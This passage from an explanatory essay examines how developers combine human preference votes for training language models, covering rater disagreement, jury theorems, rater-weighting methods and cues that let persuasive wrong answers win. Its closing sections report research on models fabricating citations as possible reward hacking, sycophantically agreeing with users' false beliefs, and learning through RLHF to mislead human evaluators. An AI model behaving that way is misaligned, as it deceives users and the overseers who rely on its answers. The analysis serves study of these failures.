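Developers must also decide how many people rate each pair. With a budget of 30,000 votes, a developer can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. The first covers more questions, and a reward model trained on many pairs can partly average out random errors across them. The second shows where raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their data mostly couldn't show this. For a test set whose labels people will read one by one, several votes per pair are more valuable, because one careless click can make a correct answer look wrong.

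Some of the best-known datasets have one vote per pair, so nobody ever took a majority:

| Dataset | Raters | Votes per pair | Combining rule | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 screened contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Mostly 1 | None for most pairs | 72.6% between raters |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | MTurk and Upwork workers, vetted by their writing | 1, from the worker in the conversation | None | About 63% between workers and researchers |
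| Dsouza and Kovatchev's relabeling of 720 Anthropic pairs | 33 graduate students | 2 | None when comparing students with one another | Weighted kappa of 0.43 for choosing and 0.48 for scoring |
| HelpSteer2 | Raters who scored each answer from 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 | One combined label; the original release left out pairs with high disagreement | Weighted kappa of 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Lay and expert raters, who could choose a tie | 4 | One combined label | Weighted kappa of 0.268 |

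The figures for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref come from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained and released the individual votes behind the combined labels.

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the datasets by quality. Percentages include agreement by chance, while weighted kappa corrects for it and gives partial credit for near misses. Anthropic's figure measures agreement between workers and researchers, while the others measure agreement among raters. Raters will also agree more if one of the two answers is obviously bad.

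Collecting several votes doesn't guarantee a majority, since four raters can split two against two. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs. In HelpSteer2 the share was 24%. Both figures exclude pairs on which raters had only slight preferences or saw a tie, so the disagreement isn't limited to close calls.

Collecting more votes on the disputed pairs may not settle them. Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled each student's direct choices with the preferences implied by their separate scores, which gave four judgements per pair instead of two. On the disputed pairs, chance-corrected agreement rose from −0.99, close to total contradiction, to −0.19, where zero is the level expected by chance. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers had selected pairs on which two students contradicted each other. They concluded that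 the pairs still had no clear label and that pooling was little better than discarding them. However, the extra judgements came from the same students, so new raters might have helped more.

### Scoring answers or comparing them

The usual argument for comparisons is that people use scales differently, which was also a weakness of Boyer-Kassem's grades. If a strict rater gives two answers 2 and 1 out of 5 and a lenient rater gives them 5 and 4, both prefer the first answer, and a direct comparison would show this.

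Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation. They created 512 items, which one can think of as online comments, and 100 artificial raters who judged whether each comment was toxic. Each comment had a true level of toxicity, defined as the level the average rater would perceive. Individual raters perceived it slightly differently, and each had a personal threshold for calling something toxic. In one method, three raters voted on each comment separately and the majority won. In the other, raters said which of two comments was more toxic, and the researchers converted the results into ratings with the Elo system from chess:

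$$R'_A = R_A + k(S_A - E_A)$$

Here R_A is comment A's current rating and R'_A is its new one. S_A is the comparison's result: 1 if A is judged more toxic, 0 if B is, and one half for a tie. E_A is the expected result given the current ratings, and k limits how far a rating can move. If A leads B by 100 points, E_A is about 0.64. With k set to 20, a win raises A's rating by 7.2 points, and a tie lowers it by 2.8, bringing the two ratings closer together.

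Comparisons did better when raters' thresholds varied widely, as expected, since raters don't need a threshold to say which of two comments is worse. When raters perceived comments differently or voted at random, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of judgements, and comparisons did better only when the researchers collected more of them. A moderate number of ties made the comparison method more accurate, but too many left it with little information. When the artificial raters were prejudiced against comments with an irrelevant feature, such as the race of the person in the profile picture, both methods reproduced the prejudice, though comparisons did so less.

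Within the limits of a simulation, this is good evidence that comparisons help when people have different standards. But the simulation tested comparisons against votes on one comment at a time, and raters of preference pairs already make comparisons, so it isn't evidence against majority votes on those pairs. More importantly, the simulation defines the truth as the average rater's view. Narimanzadeh and colleagues recommend their method only for subjective qualities, where this definition is defensible.

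They also ran a test with real people, but only to find out how many comparisons the method needs. MTurk workers compared all 820 pairs of 41 Twitter conversations, and two workers judged each pair. The researchers then checked how well smaller samples reproduced the result from the full set. The number of comparisons needed grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of conversations, instead of N² as earlier work had assumed. Needing fewer comparisons makes the method more affordable, but the test doesn't show that the full set gave the right ranking.

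Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of real raters gives less reason to favour comparisons. When students chose directly, two of them gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 19%. When the researchers worked out preferences from separate scores, both figures fell, to 54% and 14%. In the remaining cases, one student had a preference and the other didn't.

The format also changed which items were disputed. Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other, although the students and the texts were the same. Many developers discard disputed items to clean their data. This result suggests that much of what they discard depends on how they asked the question, and that a single disagreement doesn't necessarily mean an item is ambiguous.

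Scores are also useful when both answers are bad, because a developer who sees A rated 2 out of 5 and B rated 1 can decide not to train on either.

### Raters at work in 2026

Published methods describe how developers want raters to work, and reports from the technology news site 404 Media describe part of what some raters actually do. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what they think the user wants, and then rates and critiques several responses. One instruction guide defines an excellent response partly by its "helpful and accurate assistance", and internal documents also include a request for less flattery.

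Ouyang and colleagues had worried that their raters might misread what users wanted, since somebody else had written the prompts. The summary is a sensible addition because writing down what the user seems to be asking for makes some misreadings visible. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what the user has previously used the chatbot for, which gives context but raises a privacy problem. OpenAI removes usernames and tries to filter out personal details, but acknowledges that some get through.

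Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies had removed contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on these projects. One said that people used AI "all the time" and that getting caught was the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

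Other contractors are assigned to catch raters who use AI. Their instructions forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. They will presumably miss some raters who use AI and accuse some who don't, so even an exact count of dismissals wouldn't show how many use it.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage training. Some internal documents support Cox's reporting, but these descriptions of raters' conduct come from a handful of unnamed workers. They show that such conduct can happen, but not how common it is.

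The damage from a rater who answers at random or deliberately picks worse answers depends on how many votes each pair gets. If careful raters each choose the better answer 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time. Replacing one of them with a random rater lowers this to 80%, the same as a single careful rater. Replacing one with a saboteur who always picks the worse answer lowers it to 64%. With only one vote per pair, the random rater's labels are right half the time and the saboteur's are always wrong.

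Raters who use AI may not be voting independently. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a written critique may still have chosen the answer themselves. But if three raters each ask the same chatbot which explanation of lift is correct, they are like the people in Goldman's example who all repeat one rumour, and the developer has recorded a single opinion three times. If the chatbot is right, the label may still be better than the one the raters would have chosen alone.

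## Turning votes into one label

The main statistical reason to collect several votes is that a majority of independent raters can be more accurate than any one of them. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the theory in 1785 for juries and assemblies.

### Condorcet's theorem

For a preference pair, the theorem has three conditions:

- One of the two answers really is better.
- Each rater has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is above one half.
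- Raters' errors are independent, so learning that one rater got the pair wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one will.

If an odd number n of raters vote, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k raters are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. With p = 0.7 and three raters, the chance that all three are right is 34.3% (0.7³) and the chance that exactly two are right is 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority has a 78.4% chance of being right. With five raters, it is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as more raters are added.

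Under the same formula, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate when p is below one half. If each rater has a 30% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority is right 21.6% of the time with three raters and 16.3% with five.

Equal competence also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a group can become less accurate as it grows if the new members are less competent than the old ones. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and a developer adds two who are each right 60% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, which is less often than the first rater alone.

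The theorem doesn't apply to matters of taste, where p has no meaning. It also doesn't apply to a vague question until someone decides what would count as a right answer.

### Why raters' errors go together

A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes will still be correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a hot room. For raters, the common cause might be a textbook, a search result, a chatbot or a pay rate that makes everyone rush.

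With three equally competent raters, a short formula shows how much this costs. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' being right, and suppose that these pairwise correlations capture all the dependence among the three. The gain from using three raters instead of one is then

$$P_3 - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3\rho)$$

If each rater is right with probability p = 0.7, a majority vote of three is 8.4 percentage points more accurate than a single rater when errors are independent, and 5.9 points more accurate when the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.1. The gain disappears when ρ reaches one third, and above that three raters do worse than one. *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* contains a more general theorem in which positive correlation makes a jury less likely to be right, and adding members can make it worse up to a certain size, after which adding members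 helps. The paper's other theorem describes a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the jury's accuracy, so a developer can't predict the damage from a correlation coefficient alone.

Very large groups can overcome some correlation. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. That might happen if each new rater brought a different education and different sources, but it won't if a developer keeps recruiting people who learned the same physics.

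### A mixture of easy and misleading items

Suppose that on 80% of a developer's pairs, each rater is right with probability 0.9. On the other 20%, the wrong answer is attractive, as in the wing example, and each rater is right with probability 0.3. Raters' errors are independent within each type of pair.

| Raters | Easy items | Misleading items | All items | Forecast that assumes independence throughout |
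|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% | 92.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

The last column shows the accuracy a developer would predict by putting its raters' 78% accuracy into Condorcet's formula. With seven raters, that prediction is 13 points too high. Actual accuracy peaks at five raters and then falls, because it has little room to rise on the easy items and keeps dropping on the misleading ones.

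With very many raters, nearly every majority label on a misleading item is wrong, even though about 30% of raters still choose the right answer. A 70 to 30 split among a hundred raters looks decisive, and someone who sees only the labels can't tell misleading items from the others.

The limit of 80% follows from a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the Encyclopedia's article. In a very large group, the probability of a correct majority equals the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. In the example, circumstances favour the truth on 80% of items and are never neutral. The theorem also guarantees that larger groups do better if raters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. In the example, competence is 0.3 on a fifth of items and never 0.7,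 so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The example also confirms that a correlation coefficient can mislead. The correlation between two raters across all items is about 0.34, and at that value the short formula predicts no gain from adding a second and third rater. The actual gain is four points. The prediction is wrong because the dependence among raters here isn't purely pairwise.

Looking at one narrow kind of question at a time makes it more plausible that raters' votes are independent, but according to the Encyclopedia, it also makes it more likely that most raters will be wrong about some of those kinds. For example, raters may be competent on "questions about physics" but incompetent on "questions about physics that schools often teach incorrectly".

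### Giving better raters more weight

If the developer knew how accurate each rater was, it could get more accurate labels by weighting their votes than by counting them equally. When errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely to be better, the best weight for a vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. The rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and the two who are right 60% of the time get about 0.4 each, so her vote outweighs theirs combined. But developers rarely know these accuracies in advance.

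In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them from the votes alone. Suppose four raters judge the same five pairs:

| Pair | Nora | Omar | Pia | Quinn | Chance that A is better, at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 75% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | 100% | 95% | 99% |
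| 4 | B | B | A | B | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 50% | 80% | 98% |

A simplified version of the method, with one accuracy per rater, goes like this:

1. Use the vote shares as a first guess. Three of the four raters chose A on pair 1, so the chance that A is better starts at 75%.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the average chance that their votes were right. Nora's five votes have chances of 75%, 75%, 100%, 75% and 50%, which average 75%. Omar also gets 75%, Pia 65% and Quinn 55%.
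3. Recalculate the chances using these accuracies. Each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). On pair 5, Nora and Omar each multiply the odds of A by 3, while Pia's vote divides them by 1.86 and Quinn's by 1.22. The odds become about 4 to 1, or 80%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the second round, the estimates rise to 89% for Nora and Omar and fall to 63% for Pia and 43% for Quinn. The tied pair now goes to A with 98% confidence. With more rounds, the estimates approach 100% for Nora and Omar, 60% for Pia and 40% for Quinn.

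The full method keeps a table for each rater showing how often they give each verdict for each true answer. This makes it possible to correct for habits such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied it to the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). They scored each rater's reliability as the average of three estimated probabilities, which are the chances that the rater chooses A when A is better, B when B is better, and a tie when neither is.

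The mean score was 0.646 for MultiPref's 227 raters and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. A rater who ignored the answers would get one third, so both means are well above chance. The score measures how well a rater's verdicts fit the preferences that the method has inferred from everyone's votes. Those preferences could be wrong, so a score of 0.646 doesn't mean that a rater is right 64.6% of the time.

The HelpSteer2 figure should be read with more caution because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues instead used six annotation positions, treating everyone whose judgement came third in the list, for example, as one person. The six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. In MultiPref, which does identify its raters, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and the very low ones came mainly from raters who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

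The method classed 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under an equal-weight vote. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that equal-weight voting forces a winner on ambiguous pairs. They removed the ties and gave the remaining pairs more influence in training when reliable raters agreed. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one pair 0.59 and an almost evenly split pair about 0.50. Training this way usually improved the models' win rates, though not in every test. The method is a sensible way to reduce random error, but it would give the highest weight to a misconception that every rater shares.

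*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters using the covariance between their votes. Suppose we record a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and A and B are equally likely to be the better answer. If raters' errors are independent, their votes move together only because they track the truth. The covariance is then 0.64 between two raters who are each right 90% of the time, and 0.16 between one of them and a rater who is right 60% of the time. The method calculates this covariance for every pair of raters and uses the lead eigenvector of the resulting matrix as the weights, because it best accounts for the pattern of covariances. The label is the sign of the weighted sum of votes.

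They tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters who compared the movements of a simulated robot. The weighted labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points, and the advantage grew when raters differed more in skill. However, the method needs every rater to judge every pair, which large preference datasets rarely provide. The simulated raters also lacked the shared misconceptions that real people might have.

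### What happens to a correct minority

Suppose the five pairs in the table are about physics, and Quinn, who works on aerodynamics, is right about all of them. The majority label is then wrong on pairs 1 and 2, and pair 5 has no majority. The Dawid-Skene labels are wrong on all three, with high confidence on pair 5. Dawid-Skene also estimates Quinn's accuracy at 40%. Since this is below one half, her vote counts slightly against whichever answer she chooses.

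Nora and Omar could cast the same votes because they are both good at physics or because they had the same bad textbook. The method's arithmetic is correct, but it attributes their agreement to accuracy because it assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows why votes alone can't settle which raters are reliable. It gives each rater a trust value that multiplies the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater's votes count normally if the value is positive, count for little if it is near zero, and are reversed if it is negative. If you reverse every score and every trust value, the model predicts exactly the same votes, but it now treats the reliable raters as perverse and the perverse raters as reliable.

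To choose between the two versions, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber those who are systematically wrong. In synthetic tests where this held, their method chose the right version about 99% of the time. The assumption is reasonable if the worry is a few saboteurs, but much less so for questions on which most people hold the same false belief.

Weighting raters can't help in the mixed example either, even if the developer knows everyone's accuracy. The raters there are all equally accurate, each right 90% of the time on some items and 30% on others. The developer needs to know which items are misleading, and a score for each rater doesn't show this.

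Chhan and colleagues' method offers one way to detect an organised minority. In a simulation with 15 raters, 11 wanted a robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the raters' weights separated the two groups, with the minority's mostly below zero. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups no longer disagreed and the separation vanished. A developer could use this method to find a consistent group of dissenters and ask what they have in common. The weights don't show whether the group has different tastes, a shared misconception or better information.

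### Rules for when the majority is wrong

Asking raters an extra question can give a correct minority a chance. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in a 2017 *Nature* paper that Chhan and colleagues cite. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people chose something else.

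Suppose 100 raters judge the wing pair, and 70 choose the false explanation, B. These 70 don't know that B is controversial and predict that 90% of raters will choose it. The other 30 know that B is a popular mistake and predict 75%. The average prediction for B is 85.5%, but B gets only 70%. Answer A gets 30%, more than the average prediction of 14.5%, so A wins.

The rule assumes that people who know the truth often also know about the misconception, whereas people who hold the misconception often don't know that anyone disagrees. The mathematical argument also assumes that people reason correctly from evidence and agree on how likely each kind of evidence is, which may not be true of real people. If 10% of raters believe a conspiracy theory and know they are outnumbered, while the rest have barely heard of it, the theory may also be surprisingly popular. And if all 100 raters believe B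 and expect everyone else to, no answer is surprisingly popular, so the rule can't choose one.

The rule also works poorly with the usual three votes, because a single dissenter gives an answer 33% support, which is more than most people would predict for an unpopular answer. The rule would therefore often choose a lone rater's answer, even if it was a misclick. A developer would need many votes per pair as well as the predictions, which ordinary preference data don't include, so the rule seems better suited to a small, important test set than to tens of thousands of training pairs.

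In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) compare raters with the true value rather than with one another. They treat a rater's feedback as the sum of the true value, a systematic bias and random noise. If the majority's bias favours a worse option, a model that learns to maximise the average feedback will keep choosing that option, however much feedback it gets. They call this permanent separation between the learned goal and the true one "objective decoupling".

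Their remedy uses occasional trusted checks, such as a safety rule or a known fact. Every rater starts with equal weight. When a check is available, each rater m's weight changes according to

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \cdot \exp(-\eta\,|y_m - z|)$$

Here y_m is the rater's feedback, z is the trusted value and η sets how heavily errors count. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose eight of ten raters are biased, on each check they are one point further from the truth than the two honest raters, and η is 0.5. The biased group starts with four times the honest group's total weight. After three checks its weight is slightly below the honest group's, and after ten it is less than 3% of the honest group's.

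Ghasemi and Crowley tested this only in simulations. In one, an agent moved around a grid looking for a goal while avoiding lava. Four fifths of the evaluators praised a worthless square and reported the lava as a minor nuisance. Agents that followed the average or median feedback headed for the worthless square, while the agent with trusted checks learned to avoid the lava and reach the goal. In a simpler choice task, Dawid and Skene's method worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased but failed once biased evaluators were a majority. At 80%, it did as badly as plain averaging. The trusted checks still worked at 80%, but at 100% there were no honest raters to identify.

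The results depend on Ghasemi and Crowley's stated assumption that honest raters match the checks better than biased ones. This is easy to satisfy in the grid because the biased evaluators lie about the lava and the check is about lava. A developer labeling questions about wings would need checks that expose mistakes about wings. If its test questions cover arithmetic and capital cities, a rater who believes the school theory of lift may pass them all and gain influence. The method also gives each rater a single weight, so it has the same difficulty with raters who are good on some topics and bad on others, unless the developer keeps a separate record for each topic.

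### What a majority label discards

Even a correct majority label omits the size of the majority and the reasons for the dissent. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement they found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories. They developed the categories from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

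| Class | Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
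| Errors | Invented facts, broken outputs and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), so the percentages are approximate. But the disagreements have varied causes, which is a problem for any method that treats dissent as a sign of an unreliable rater. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the program in the first person, and the other starts acting like it. A developer could learn from a split vote that the request has two sensible readings. If the developer keeps only the majority label, one reading counts as right, and Dawid and Skene's method might score the raters who preferred the other as less reliable.

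Huang and colleagues say that their inferred "true preference" is meant to summarise conflicting opinions, not to impose one objectively correct answer. That is a fair description for matters of taste. It also means that a rater may get a low reliability score simply for liking short answers.

### Keeping, sharing or dropping split votes

Keeping the majority label is the simplest policy, and it suits designers who want one consistent answer and whose raters' errors are mostly random. But it treats a two-to-one vote like a unanimous one, even though in the mixed example with three raters, a unanimous label is right 89.5% of the time and a two-to-one label only 67.9%.

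Keeping the vote shares preserves this difference, and is the natural choice when the developer wants to know what a community thinks. But a share based on three votes is very imprecise. If two of three raters choose B, the 95% confidence interval for B's support in the wider population runs from about 9% to 99%. More votes would narrow the range. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models predict similarly strong preferences for disputed and agreed pairs, even when trained on every vote, so keeping the shares doesn't guarantee that a model will use them.

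Some developers drop split pairs, as in the original release of HelpSteer2. Whether this makes the remaining labels more accurate depends on how many raters see through the misleading items. The next table compares the two policies for three raters, first with the original 30% and then with only 5% who get misleading items right:

| Policy | Pairs kept (30% see through) | Accuracy | Pairs kept (5% see through) | Accuracy |
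|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label for every pair | 100% | 82.1% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 66% | 89.5% | 76% | 77.2% |

In the first case, dropping split pairs helps a lot because raters disagree more often on misleading items than on easy ones. In the second, almost everyone makes the same mistake on misleading items, so these pass the filter more often than easy ones. The developer discards a quarter of its data and gets slightly less accurate labels. In both cases, about 99% or more of the remaining errors are on misleading items, so the surviving data look clean even though most of the errors left in them are shared by raters.

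Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models' general abilities only on items where people agree, so that a model isn't penalised for a reasonable policy, such as asking what the user meant when a prompt is unclear. This is a good reason to remove items where raters disagree about taste or an ambiguous request. On factual questions, though, the dissenter may be right, so a developer who can afford it should have an expert check a split pair before deleting it.

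## When persuasive wrong answers win the vote

Raters who were taught the same false theory will make the same mistake, but so will raters who judge text in the same way. A rater with a minute to compare two answers on an unfamiliar subject can't check every claim, and may lose money by trying. She can quickly see how sure each answer sounds, how long it is, how well it reads, whether it cites anything and whether it fits what she already believes. If most raters rely on these cues, a wrong answer that does well on them can win the vote even when no rater held a false belief about the subject beforehand.

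### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the errors they saw in each text, and the researchers marked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

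The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. Workers saw more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, while the researchers saw fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. The researchers sometimes showed workers a text that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the change of prompt didn't make its facts any less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then judge individual errors to match. The workers were paying attention, since they rated the misplaced text below the one next to it more than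 97% of the time.

In that experiment, the researchers took the most common of four workers' verdicts on each error, and they describe the tone experiment's set-up as similar. If they combined votes the same way in the tone experiment, the effect of tone survived a small majority vote, as an error shared among workers would. The main weakness is that the researchers used their own marks as the reference, and they admit that these were not strictly unbiased.

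A confident tone can mislead raters if models use it without good grounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) took political statements already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, estimated GPT-4's internal certainty about whether each was true, and measured how assertive its explanation sounded. People's impressions of assertiveness were only weakly related to the model's certainty, and the explanations were far too assertive when certainty was low. A rater who rewarded those explanations for sounding sure would mostly have been rewarding a writing style. However, internal certainty isn't the same as being right, and newer models may do better.

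### Fluency and length

Readers can also find a doubtful answer as convincing as a professional's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers.

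| | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| How well readers understood it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.48 | 4.58 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers slightly higher than the doctors' on validity and trust, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They found the low-accuracy answers significantly easier to understand, so clear writing may have helped, and at least one of the doctors' answers is full of typing errors. However, the three groups of answers had similar lengths and readability scores, and nobody varied the clarity while keeping the medical content the same.

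The "low accuracy" class also included answers that weren't plainly wrong, such as those to which three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians who set these labels knew that the answers came from an AI. When Shekar and colleagues asked other physicians to judge without knowing the source, those physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers about equally. So some of the readers' trust may have been reasonable.

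Participants in this study also didn't choose between two answers. If they had seen a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy answer to the same question side by side, they might have preferred the more accurate one, as the averages in the table suggest. The study suggests that lay approval of a medical answer is weak evidence of its accuracy, but it can't show how often a wrong answer would win a preference vote.

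Length can matter because a longer message has room for more arguments. The best recent evidence is about persuasion, not rating. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested recent models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People said how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then answered again.

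The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and done an average of eight hours of paid research. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied almost immediately. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words per message and a human writing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers changed length and speed together, so length alone may not explain the drop. The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the larger amount of information it supplied.

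The advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). It extended to behaviour, with the AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The result shows that current models can persuade people through text alone, more than skilled humans can, so a developer shouldn't assume that raters will resist a detailed argument for a false claim. It doesn't show that wrong AI answers win preference votes, however. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, whereas a chatbot answering a question about wings has no such instruction. The topics were also policies, on which reasonable people differ, and someone who changes her mind after reading ten relevant facts may have good reason to.

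### Apparent evidence and agreement

An answer looks better supported if it cites sources, and a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell a real source from an invented one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open-weights models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave for them was invented. Some of the models were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The others had gone through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences.

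Asking for citations raised the rate of fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number, without information on whether the sources existed. The preference model scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

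No human raters took part, so the 86% applies to a deliberately naive judge. The experiments also didn't change the reward during training, and Naboulsi accepts that the models may have just been following the instruction to cite something. His verdict on whether reward causes fake citations is "possibly, but not proven". The evidence from people is thinner but points the same way. For example, Anthropic crowd workers often preferred replies with dead web links.

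Raters may also favour an answer that agrees with them. A related habit in models is called sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines narrowly as agreeing with a false belief implied by the user's prompt. The definition excludes mistakes that the model would make without the hint. Suppose a user writes, "Since the air above the wing has to catch up with the air below, how much faster does it go?" An answer that calculates a speed is sycophantic, and a good answer would say that the air doesn't have to catch up. Although the user's belief affects what the model writes, the vote depends on what the raters believe. If they learned the same theory as the user, they will think the correction is wrong.

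*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), is an early study of this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, but note that the model in Sharma's human study had explicit instructions to deceive. The study therefore shows what raters can fall for, but not how often they would meet such answers in ordinary work.

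### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people when nobody has asked it to, an effect they call unintended sophistry. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

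Both tasks have reference labels that don't depend on hurried raters. For the passages, three to five people had chosen the correct answer without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

The researchers trained the passage model in two ways. One used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The other used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about passages. For programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests supplied with each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts about as well as one person's verdicts did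 with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

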